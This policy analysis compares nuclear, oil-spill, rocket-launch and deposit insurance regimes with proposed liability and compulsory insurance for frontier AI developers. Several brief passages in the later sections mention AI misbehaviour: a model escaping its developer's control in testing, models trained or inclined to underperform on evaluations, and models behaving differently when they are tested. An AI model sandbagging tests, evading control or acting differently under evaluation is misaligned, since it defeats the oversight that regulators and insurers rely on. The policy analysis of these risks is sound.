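American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) manages the pool. In 2019, its 23 member companies kept about two-thirds of the risk, an insurer owned by the nuclear utilities took 27%, and reinsurers around the world took the rest.

ANI's premiums depend on a reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating record. Size and location usually matter most, so a large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside. According to *Engineering for Safety*, ANI's engineers visit plants to gather information for setting premiums and to recommend ways of making accidents rarer or less damaging. ANI compares each reactor's record, including its radioactive releases and regulatory performance, with the records of all the others, and then lowers or raises its premium.

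In 2025 the average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. According to ANI's *Insurance*, that limit applies to the whole life of the site rather than to each year or accident, although ANI can restore it after a claim.

Operators may also get much of the premium back. About three-quarters of it goes into a reserve for claims, and ten years later ANI returns part of the unused money. In 2018 it refunded $53 million, 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. These refunds depend on claims across the whole industry, so a careful operator gets less back if others have accidents. That gives operators some reason to care about each other's safety, but the retrospective premium gives them a much stronger one.

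### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, and nobody has detected any effect on public health. Insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours after the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced money for food and lodging, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over economic losses.

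The insurers paid about $71 million, including $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses, mostly legal. They had $140 million available at the time, so the second layer was not needed, and no American accident has reached it since. The speed of the first payments was an achievement of the scheme, though the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

Legal costs have taken an even larger share of other claims. By the end of 2018, ANI had paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents, including about $371 million in expenses. Legal costs come out of the same layers as compensation, so years of litigation after a disaster would leave less for its victims.

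The Fukushima accident was far more severe and fell under a different liability system. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Japanese plant, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law put no cap on the liability of the operator, TEPCO, but only about $1.1 billion in private funds is available under that law. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate more than $200 billion, which also includes costs such as replacement electricity and lost reputation.

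TEPCO could not have paid either sum. Two months after the accident, the government agreed to support the company on condition that it set no upper limit on compensation. The state created an institution to finance the payments, backed by government bonds worth 5 trillion yen (about $60 billion) and by contributions from Japan's other nuclear operators. Those contributions resemble retrospective premiums, except that Japan arranged them after the disaster.

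Under Price-Anderson, three reactors failing at one site would count separately, so American operators and insurers would together owe up to $47.8 billion. That is much more than TEPCO's private cover but about half of the lower estimate for Fukushima. The government would have had to intervene after an accident that large whether liability was capped or unlimited.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call Price-Anderson a subsidy because operators don't pay to insure damage above the cap. Another complaint, according to an EBSCO reference article, is that the law protects plants even when negligence or misconduct caused the accident.

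The report by Arceneaux and colleagues allows a rough estimate of what this protection is worth. It lists the worst accidents that operators modelled when renewing the licences of five plants. The most expensive, at the Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan, would cause $56.8 billion of damage outside the plant and has a probability of about seven in a million per year. The industry would pay $16.3 billion, leaving $40.5 billion uncovered. Multiplying that by the probability gives an expected uncovered loss of about $290,000 a year. At two of the five plants, even the worst modelled accident would cost less than the cap.

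This estimate counts only one scenario and relies on the operators' own odds, which may be too low. The premiums that nuclear insurers once charged implied that serious accidents were about 50 times more likely than a government-commissioned report had estimated. If the Fermi figure were too low by the same factor, the uncovered loss would be nearly $15 million a year.

Another way to measure the subsidy is to estimate what the missing cover would cost. Suppose insurers sold one $40.5 billion layer for the whole industry, held a tenth of that amount as capital, and paid investors 8% a year on it. The capital would cost $324 million a year, or about $3.4 million per reactor. That is three times the present premium for a single-reactor site, before any charge for expected losses. Critics are therefore right that the protection has value, but its value depends mostly on the chance of an accident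 that has never happened in the United States.

Defenders of the Act point out that the government has never paid anything towards the public's claims for an accident at a commercial reactor. This is weak evidence, since free insurance can be valuable even if no one ever claims on it, and the cap protects operators only from accidents so rare that several decades without one were always likely.

The better argument for the cap is that, in return, victims get a claim on the whole industry. Without the cap, an operator would pay until it went bankrupt, and victims would wait years for a share of what remained. In 2020 the layers of cover totalled $13.4 billion, more than the private funds available in the next ten countries combined.

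The argument justifies a large shared fund, but not necessarily such a low limit on what the responsible operator pays. A utility with $20 billion in assets and one failed reactor would owe at most $165.9 million in retrospective premiums, however reckless it had been. Congress could keep the shared layer and still make that utility pay more. Arceneaux and colleagues acknowledge the moral hazard, because once damage passes the cap, an operator has less financial reason to prevent a very large release than a smaller one.

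### Who made reactors safer?

Trout (2024) treats nuclear insurance as a successful precedent, but the insurance's effect on safety is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that keeps reactors safe.

ANI says its inspections supplement those of the NRC and of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also visits plants and shares good practice. The NRC licenses every reactor and maintains risk models covering the whole operating fleet. In 2019 its inspectors recorded 422 findings, nearly all of them minor. After Fukushima, the NRC required plants to prepare for the loss of all power, improve their emergency plans and install new instruments in the pools that hold used fuel. But Fukushima did not change ANI's premiums, although one member left ANI's insurance pool.

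The insurers' prices are probably too low to influence operators much. Even if engineers' reports can change a premium by 40%, as Trout and colleagues estimate, that is about $440,000 a year for an average single-reactor site. Whatever the premium, an operator has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown because it has far more to lose from damage to its own plant. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid.

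Insurance may have done more to improve safety through conditions of cover than through prices. The utilities' own insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites accounts that describe the institute as very effective. In one case, after a utility ignored warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But the institute's power came partly from the threat of action by the NRC, so this is at best evidence that insurance and regulation work well together.

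Nobody can compare insured American reactors with similar uninsured ones, or reactors under this regulator with unregulated ones. The petrol stations in Michigan and Illinois did allow that kind of comparison for risk-rated premiums.

### Liability for critical AI occurrences

Trout proposes a similar regime for developers of frontier models. It would apply only to a "critical AI occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define such events by the amount of damage, how the system failed, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or the target (such as a power grid).

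A developer's liability for these events would be strict, exclusive and limited. The developer could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Only the developer would be liable, not a hospital or bank that used the model. Trout would cap the liability well above what the developer could pay from its own assets.

Developers would also have to carry insurance. Trout supports this partly because developers may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause (the judgment-proof problem) and because the leading companies probably underestimate the danger. A compulsory premium charges them for a risk they would otherwise ignore. Trout also expects insurers to pool their capacity, as they did for reactors. Because the pooled insurers would not be competing with each other, Trout expects them to model accidents, fund research and press for stricter regulation.

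Covering events that "easily could have" been catastrophic would extend liability to near misses. If the intrusion into Hugging Face qualified, OpenAI would owe the company's repair costs whether or not it had taken reasonable care. Trout's scheme would require only a decision about whether the event qualified, whereas under Weil's a jury would have to put a price on the disaster that did not happen. The drawback of Trout's simpler approach is that the developer would pay for a very dangerous near miss as if it were an ordinary accident. Insurers might learn a good deal from such claims, but the payments would deter very little.

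The cap is also open to question. Trout argues that raising it much beyond $200 billion would reduce how much developers do without making them more careful. But strict liability is supposed to reduce an activity if its remaining danger exceeds its benefits even after reasonable care, though Trout's objection would be fair for most industries. Trout answers that frontier AI may bring large benefits that developers do not capture, which is also one of Ramakrishnan's arguments for negligence.

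### How far the analogy holds

In 2020 the United States had 94 operating reactors at 56 sites. An insurer could visit all of them, and none could be moved or copied the way software can. An AI developer can run copies of one model for thousands of businesses at once, and if it publishes the weights, anyone can make more. An insurer would then cover systems it cannot find, whose safeguards other people may have removed.

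Reactor accidents are also easier to attribute than harms from AI. Radioactive material comes from a particular plant and spreads over a particular area, so American Nuclear Insurers can base premiums partly on how many people live nearby. The harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack is not confined to one area, and strict liability would not help victims who cannot tell whose model the attacker used.

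Reactors can share a weakness too. When Arceneaux and colleagues wrote, 19 of the 31 American boiling water reactors had the same containment design as the ones that failed at Fukushima. But that weakness led to an accident only where a tsunami struck, and the American reactors kept running. A flaw in a popular AI model could let an attacker exploit every copy on the same day. AI is easier to manage in one respect, because a developer that hosts its own model can correct or withdraw every copy within hours, while refitting a reactor takes far longer. But a developer can't correct or withdraw every copy of a model whose weights it has published.

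The shared layer would be harder to copy for AI because there are so few frontier developers. A $5.5 billion loss costs $58 million per reactor when split among 95 reactors, but would cost five developers $1.1 billion each. To cover everything between $20 billion of private insurance and a $200 billion cap, each of the five would owe $36 billion. Anthropic had enough cash for that in 2026, but a smaller developer would not. The disaster might also frighten customers and investors away from the whole industry just as the payments fell due.

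Trout also departs from Price-Anderson, which makes the company that runs a reactor liable and protects the company that designed it. For AI, the closest match to a reactor operator is often the deployer, which decides what the model controls and who supervises it. Trout would protect the deployer and make the developer liable, on the grounds that developers can prevent accidents more cheaply as models become more autonomous. This is plausible when a model escapes its developer's control, but less so when a water company connects a model to its pumps without a manual override, because exclusive liability would remove that company's legal reason to be careful.

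The largest difference between nuclear and AI insurance may be the regulator. ANI insures plants that the NRC has already licensed, and it can draw on decades of official inspections and accident studies. An insurer of frontier AI would have to do much more of this work itself. Trout accepts that insurance cannot fully replace regulation, but thinks it could be more effective than what public institutions can now manage. The nuclear record can't support that second claim, because American nuclear insurers have always had a strong regulator.

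Nuclear rules were also designed for a technology that changes slowly. In 2021 the NRC recommended extending Price-Anderson for only ten years, mainly because new reactor designs were coming, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress instead extended it for 40 years, to the end of 2065. The NRC (2026) has proposed faster licensing for large numbers of microreactors, so the nuclear industry may become less like the one the Act was written for.

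The nuclear analogy is closest for models that a developer is still testing or runs only on its own servers. There are few such developers, an insurer could send engineers to inspect them, and logs can record what a model did. The Hugging Face intrusion began in that setting. Product liability doesn't cover this setting, so strict liability would fill a gap. For openly published models, an insurer could examine the developer's tests before release, but afterwards it would have no facility to inspect and no operator to charge a premium.

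## Oil tankers, rocket launches and banks: cover and premiums that rise with risk

Operators of large American reactors carry the same $500 million of insurance whether or not the site is near a city. Rules in some other industries vary more with risk. A larger oil tanker has a higher liability limit, a more dangerous rocket launch needs more insurance, and a riskier bank pays a higher premium.

### Oil: a limit that rises with tonnage

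In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Under the Act, those responsible for a spill can owe cleanup costs, damages for harm to property and natural resources, and other people's lost profits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). A hotel that loses guests because of oil on the beach can therefore claim, which it usually couldn't do under negligence. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* describes the liability as strict, joint and several. "Joint and several" means that victims can collect the full amount from any one responsible party.

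In return, shipowners get a cap. The Coast Guard multiplies a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume, by a fixed rate. Rates that took effect in 2023 for tankers above 3,000 gross tons give these limits:

| Tanker | Rate per gross ton | Liability limit |
|---|---|---|
| Double hull, 40,000 tons | $2,500 | $100 million |
| Double hull, 80,000 tons | $2,500 | $200 million |
| Single hull, 80,000 tons | $4,000 | $320 million |

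The limit therefore depends on the tanker's size and one safety feature, a second hull, which makes a leak less likely. It does not take into account the crew's training or the owner's accident record.

Before a ship of more than 300 gross tons can use American ports, its owner must get a certificate from the Coast Guard showing that the owner can pay up to the limit of its liability. Usually an insurer or another guarantor guarantees the payment, and victims can claim from the guarantor directly. The Coast Guard can turn away a ship that has no certificate.

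The cap does not apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. But the guarantor still owes only the original limit, and the owner must pay the rest. The owner is often a company with no large asset except the ship, so the judgment-proof problem returns in the cases where the owner behaved worst.

The best-known test of the Act came in April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and more than 100 million gallons of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. The Act made the well's owners pay for the whole cleanup but capped their liability for other damage at $75 million. BP and the other responsible parties eventually paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, including cleanup costs that the cap didn't cover. BP had said early on that it would not rely on the cap, and in 2014 a federal judge found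 the company grossly negligent.

Victims of the Deepwater Horizon spill depended on BP's wealth for compensation. The Congressional Research Service warns that a similar spill involving other companies could end differently. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays claims when the responsible party doesn't, and reimburses a party whose payments exceed its liability limit. But the fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on one spill, about 2% of what Deepwater Horizon cost. Its entire 2024 balance of $9.6 billion would have covered a seventh of that cost.

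Most of the fund's money came from a tax of 9 cents on each barrel of oil. A tanker carrying 2 million barrels brings in $180,000 of tax, however careful its owner is. Refiners and importers usually pay the tax, rather than the shipowner, and they generally pass the cost on to their customers, according to Argus Media. The tax slightly discourages the use of oil, but an owner who spends $1 million on better navigation equipment doesn't reduce the tax. The owner's incentive to take care comes from its own liability and from the government's right to recover what the fund spends.

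The tax is only loosely tied to risk in other ways, too. The fund covers fuel spills from cargo ships, which pay nothing into it. Oil from oil sands is also exempt. The IRS confirmed that the tax expired on December 31, 2025, and The Tax Adviser reported that it had still not been renewed in June 2026. It had lapsed before, once for more than a decade. The fund can operate on its savings for a while, since it earned $362 million in interest in 2024, but its income depends more on when Congress renews the tax than on the risk of a spill.

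A government can set a tanker's liability limit by tonnage because it can measure the ship from the outside, and a tanker can't spill more oil than it carries. The hazard from a well is much harder to measure, since oil flows until someone plugs it, and the flat $75 million limit did not reflect how much could come out. An AI model is more like the well. A government could measure the computing power that a developer used to train it, but that number puts no upper bound on the damage. A small model that helps someone make a pathogen could do more harm than a huge one that writes advertisements.

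The Coast Guard can also stop an uncertified ship at the harbour, while a foreign developer can reach American users over the internet. The rule that removes the cap after a safety breach works because federal regulations cover tankers in detail, but frontier developers are subject to few detailed safety rules.

### Rockets: insuring the maximum probable loss

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States. For each licence, it calculates a maximum probable loss and requires the company to insure that amount or show in some other way that it can pay. The maximum probable loss is the largest loss the FAA considers reasonably likely, not the worst possible one. For losses to the general public, the regulation, eCFR's *Financial Responsibility*, sets that threshold at a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring or higher.

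The FAA simulates tens of thousands of ways a launch could go, using the rocket's path, its possible failures, where the debris would fall and who lives there. It counts $3 million for each casualty. In about 80% of cases, possible casualties rather than property damage determine how much cover the flight itself requires, according to *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a report by an industry committee that advises the FAA.

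Suppose the simulations for an imaginary rocket produce these results:

| Chance that a launch does at least this much harm | Casualties | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | $3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 | $90 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 | $900 million |

The company must buy $90 million of cover, close to the $100 million that the committee describes as common. The $900 million accident does not affect the requirement. If a second rocket had the same 1 in 10 million loss but could also kill 10,000 people in a still rarer accident, it would need the same $90 million of cover.

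The amount also depends heavily on the value assigned to each casualty, which the FAA has kept at $3 million since 1986. The US emergency management agency valued a life at $7.5 million in 2020. At that value, the imaginary rocket would need $225 million of cover. The committee wants to keep the $3 million, partly because some of the casualties would be injuries rather than deaths.

In 1996 the FAA considered a threshold of 1 in 1 million, but it thought launches from federal sites were already so safe that the maximum probable loss would then be zero. No one would have had to buy insurance, and the agency did not think Congress had intended that. It therefore chose 1 in 10 million, which was low enough to produce a real requirement. GAO (2018), Congress's auditor, found that the FAA had since improved its loss model without re-evaluating the thresholds, which divide the risk between companies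 and the government.

The committee, whose members include companies that would pay less under the change, wants the FAA to switch to a threshold of 1 in 1 million, which would reduce the imaginary rocket's cover to $3 million. It points out that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no one in the uninvolved public. That record is weak evidence about risks this small. After 1,000 launches without an injury, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of one per launch is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times the proposed threshold. The committee's argument therefore has to rest on the simulations, and it complains that the FAA refused to give it full access to the contractor's reports on how they work.

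The FAA can't require more than $500 million of cover for claims by the public, regardless of the simulation results. The cap is lower if the world's insurers don't offer that much at a reasonable cost. A separate requirement for damage to government property uses a looser probability threshold, 1 in 100,000, and is capped at $100 million.

The insurance required for SpaceX's Starship rose with the hazard. The company needed $198 million of cover for short test hops by an early prototype, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX Starship Launch Insurance Requirement Jumps To $198 Million*. The full rocket's licence required $548 million, of which $500 million was for the launch, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX's Starship No Longer Fully Reusable, Requires $548 Million Insurance Coverage*. The launch figure equals the legal ceiling, so the calculated loss may have been higher. Once a rocket reaches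 the ceiling, making it more dangerous no longer increases the insurance it needs. The actual damage has been far smaller. When a Starship exploded in April 2023, it left nearby Port Isabel, Texas, with broken windows, damaged cars and a coating of dust, according to Taft's *SpaceX's Starship Explosion Shows the Need for Robust Commercial Space Insurance*.

The regulation also sets terms for the policy. The insurer must pay from the first dollar, unless the company has set aside money for its retention. It must still pay if the company goes bankrupt or stops paying the premium. These terms protect victims well but reduce the insurer's leverage over a careless company.

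If claims exceed the insurance, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. Congress has to approve the money, which doesn't cover a company's wilful misconduct. The company is liable for claims beyond the government's limit, according to SWK's *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*. SpaceNews reports that the arrangement was due to end in September 2025, but Congress extended it to September 2028.

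By the FAA's odds, the government's promise is worth very little. If a launch has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing losses that exceed its insurance, and every such accident used up the whole $4 billion, the expected cost would be $400 per launch. If the chance were 1,000 times higher, the expected cost would be $400,000. The chance could be higher than 1 in 10 million for a rocket at the insurance ceiling, and the government carries that extra risk without charging for it.

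This system works only if someone can calculate the worst case. A launch lasts minutes, follows a planned path and drops debris according to known physics, and the FAA knows roughly how many people are underneath. A frontier model may stay in use for years, and the harm it does may depend on what a criminal tries. A developer could list the ways a disaster could happen and estimate the odds of each, as Weil proposes for punitive damages, but nobody can currently distinguish a 1 in 10 million risk of an engineered epidemic from a 1 in 10,000 risk. The estimated losses could also be so large that the required cover always equalled the ceiling. Every frontier developer would then need the same amount of cover, regardless of its risk.

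The method might work for narrower activities. A test of a model's hacking ability has a start, an end and a known set of connected machines, so a regulator could at least estimate the repair costs if the model escaped. The intrusion into Hugging Face suggests that the estimate would have to include machines the developer never meant to connect.

### Banks: premiums based on a score

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, insures deposits at American banks, normally up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. For nearly 60 years after it began in 1934, every bank paid the same rate, according to an FDIC staff history. After the banking crises of the 1980s and early 1990s, Congress told the agency to charge riskier banks higher premiums, and it began doing so in 1993. The law now requires rates to reflect how likely a bank is to cause a loss to the insurance fund,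 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deposit Insurance and the Failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*.

The formula is simple:

*Premium = (average total assets − average tangible equity) × rate*

Tangible equity is roughly the shareholders' own money in the bank, so the first part of the formula measures what the bank owes to others. A bank with $100 billion in assets and $10 billion in tangible equity would pay premiums on $90 billion. Large banks' yearly rates run from 0.05% to 0.32% before adjustments, so this bank would pay between $45 million and $288 million. If it earns 1% on its assets, or $1 billion a year, the difference between the lowest and highest rates is about a quarter of its profit, which is a much stronger incentive than nuclear insurers' discounts.

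The FDIC sets premium rates for banks with less than $10 billion in assets using seven financial ratios and examiners' ratings. It chose these measures because they help predict whether a bank will fail within three years, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026). The FDIC uses a separate scorecard for larger banks and another for the most complex ones. The large-bank scorecard combines examiners' ratings with measures of how well the bank could withstand asset losses or a loss of funding, then adjusts the result for how much the bank's failure would cost the deposit insurance fund.

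Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market changes. FDIC staff can also change a large bank's score when they think the formula has missed something. In one case, the FDIC (2020) added 5 points to the score of a bank that held many securities backed by bundles of corporate loans. The bank objected that the securities were unlikely to lose money, but the agency kept the 5 points because the formula alone understated the bank's risk compared with other large banks.

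Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were above the insured limit. Customers with uninsured money had good reason to leave quickly, and they tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Signature Bank failed two days later, and First Republic Bank failed in May.

The scores had been of little use as warnings. According to GAO, supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory until June 2022, when they downgraded it. They began work on an enforcement action that August but had not finished when the bank failed. First Republic had an overall rating of 2 from 2018 until it failed, and examiners raised its liquidity rating to 1 in 2021 despite its reliance on uninsured deposits, according to Reg Report's *First Republic Bank was rated 2 throughout four years* (2023).

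Kupiec (2023) told the Senate it was "highly unlikely" that Silicon Valley Bank had paid anything near an appropriate premium, because the formula for large banks did not seem to account for the risks that sank the bank. This is one expert's judgment, but the examiners' ratings support it. Those ratings feed into the premium, so a slow downgrade also delays the increase.

Examiners judged First Republic's funding excellent, while at Silicon Valley Bank they saw some of the trouble but acted too slowly. First Republic's failure also followed a loss of confidence that had spread from the first two banks to fail. A score based on one bank at a time will tend to miss such correlated losses.

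To stop the panic, the government protected all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including the uninsured ones. As of March 2024, the FDIC estimated that the two failures had cost $22.5 billion, of which $19.2 billion came from protecting uninsured deposits. It recovered the $19.2 billion by charging other banks on their uninsured deposits above $5 billion. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023) set the rate at 0.0336% a quarter, so a bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits owed $33.6 million each quarter. The last payment was due in March 2026.

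This charge resembles the retrospective premiums of the nuclear industry, except that it fell most heavily on banks with a feature that had made the failures so costly. The charge came too late to influence the banks that failed. The rescue may also have weakened the incentive to be careful, since, as GAO noted in 2025, banks and depositors may now expect another one. Trout calls this effect "charity hazard".

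Risk-rated deposit insurance depends on examiners with access. Banks must show examiners their books and file standard financial reports every quarter, while frontier developers mostly decide for themselves what outside testers may see. A law could change that, but it couldn't supply the kind of long experience with failures that the FDIC has with banks. The formula for small banks is statistical, which is possible because many of them have failed. Large banks fail rarely and for varied reasons, so their scorecard needs more judgment, and it was their ratings that proved so misleading in 2023. The handful of frontier developers would be even harder to score.

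A change that the FDIC proposed in June 2026 may be easier to copy. Along with a general cut in rates, it would offer large banks two further discounts of 0.005% each. A bank would earn one by showing that it could assemble, within 48 hours, the documents a buyer would need if the bank failed, and the other by giving the agency temporary access to its data systems. Each discount would save the imaginary bank $4.5 million a year. The FDIC can check these conditions directly, without having to predict whether a bank will fail. An insurer could charge a developer less for proving in a drill that it can shut down every copy of a model it hosts, or that it can give investigators complete logs within two days.

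## Setting required cover by a developer's size and capability

A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance would have to specify which developers it covers, which harms a policy must include, how much cover is enough, which insurers may sell it, and what happens if no insurer will. Regulators set the amount for tankers by the ship's tonnage and for rocket launches by simulating an accident, but there is no agreed measure of how much damage an AI model could do.

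The law would also depend on a working liability system. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state policy paper, that compulsory insurance stops reflecting risk wherever companies don't have to pay for the harm they cause. If a developer's expected harm is $100 million a year but victims can recover only a tenth of it, the insurer will price the policy for $10 million in expected payouts.

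### The thresholds in three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have already defined which AI developers are large enough to regulate. Their laws impose safety and reporting duties, and Illinois adds yearly audits from 2028, but none requires insurance. Lawmakers could use the same definitions in an insurance mandate.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the California law covers about five to eight companies.

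California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. (SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, is a separate proposal with a higher threshold.) The California text, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, includes risks from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it. An insurance mandate with the same wording would apply to a model that escaped during testing, which product liability does not.

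The fines in current state AI laws would be too small to enforce an insurance mandate. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York has cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to the same amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If the required cover cost a developer $160 million a year, the state would have to fine it about once a week before insurance became cheaper. A mandate would need a stronger sanction, such as a ban on releasing new models, comparable to the Coast Guard's power to turn away an uninsured tanker.

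### Revenue, assets and computing power

Revenue is easy to check because companies already have to report it, but it measures last year's sales. A laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and no product would have almost no revenue, however dangerous the model it was testing. A developer whose sales jumped from $50 million to $2 billion would not count as large until the following year.

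A developer's assets show how much it could pay its victims, but how they should affect the required cover depends on what the cover is for. If the aim is compensation, the required cover should fall as assets rise, because a richer developer can pay more claims itself. If the aim is to have an outsider with money at stake inspect the most powerful developers, cover shouldn't fall as assets rise. A legislature would have to choose between these aims before it could use assets to set the requirement.

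Computing power is more useful in one respect, since a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. A regulator could therefore demand cover before there is a model that could escape or be misused. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the amended New York law counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). So a start-up that fine-tuned somebody else's huge model could count as a frontier developer, though not as a large one.

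New York first defined a large developer as a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. The law also counted distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, as frontier models if they cost more than $5 million to make. But a small firm that distilled a dangerous model for $6 million would not have had a large developer's duties, because it had not spent $100 million. On March 27, 2026, the governor signed an amendment that replaced this test with one based on revenue, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

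A fixed computing threshold also goes out of date. Only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Many of those 200 will be ordinary by the standards of 2030, and better training methods will let some developers build dangerous models below the threshold. One remedy is to let an official change the number. A federal executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models, for example, leaves its threshold to the director of the National Security Agency. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) similarly proposes compulsory cover for frontier developers, with eligibility rules that adapt over time.

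### Dangerous capabilities and perplexity

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure more directly the risks that worry an insurer. Testers could check whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a simulated company's network, and each such ability could raise the required cover. A developer could then lower its required cover by removing the ability, which would make no difference under a rule based on revenue.

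A developer could try to reduce its required cover without reducing the danger. The Illinois law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets them write those thresholds themselves. Linking required cover to these thresholds would reward developers for setting them high. Independent testing would help, although a developer could still train a model to do badly on questions it expected the testers to ask.

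The models may also make the tests less reliable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects future models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If a model behaves differently in a test than in use, the result is little help in deciding how much insurance its developer should carry.

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure means a better model, and measuring it does not require a list of dangerous tasks. The proposal concerns the pace of development, not insurance, but a legislature that wants a single number for setting required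 cover might find perplexity attractive because it has kept falling as models improved, while many benchmarks became too easy to be useful.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that perplexity is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important drawback for insurance is that developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. A rule based on perplexity would have required the same cover for both.

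Such a rule would also become weaker with time. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among published reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier of published models. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for models that developers keep private. If it does, a model just outside the threshold in 2028 would be considerably more capable than one just outside it today.

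Comparing developers is harder still because their models split text into pieces, called tokens, differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 100 units. If one splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 150, their average errors per token are 0.80 and 0.67, so the second wrongly looks better. A regulator could correct for this by measuring error per word or per character.

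Deliberate gaming would be harder to correct. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. A developer that trained such a model would get a poor score on ordinary text but might give up very little capability. They still think perplexity limits would be good as one measure among several. For insurance, general ability is only part of what matters. A model that had never seen any advanced biology might predict most text very well but be useless to someone making a pathogen.

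In a comparison of AI with nuclear power, Reddy suggests judging the whole company instead, including its monitoring and product safeguards. An insurer could use that information to set a premium, but it is less suitable for setting a legal minimum, because two inspectors could reach different answers about the same company.

### Weil's scaled requirement

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), which describes a talk at Harvard, reports that Weil would make required cover rise with potentially dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 Weil explained that the government could set the minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers would judge developers' safety using the computing power behind each model, its test results and how widely the developer had released it.

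A one-year policy would cover all of the developer's operations, and ordinary model updates would not require a new one. A new frontier training run, unexpected capabilities or a decision to publish a model's weights would make the insurer reassess the risk. Weil compares this with workers' compensation insurance, for which an employer pays a premium based on estimated payroll and settles the difference when it knows the actual figure.

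Weil says the government could set the minimum cover and check insurers' solvency without expert judgment about which models are safe. That is true of checking solvency but less true of setting the minimum, because if cover rises with dangerous capability, somebody has to decide which capabilities a model has. The government could leave that to the insurer, which would collect a larger premium on a larger policy. But a developer could then shop for the insurer that put its model in the lowest category, and Weil criticises private certifiers for the same problem.

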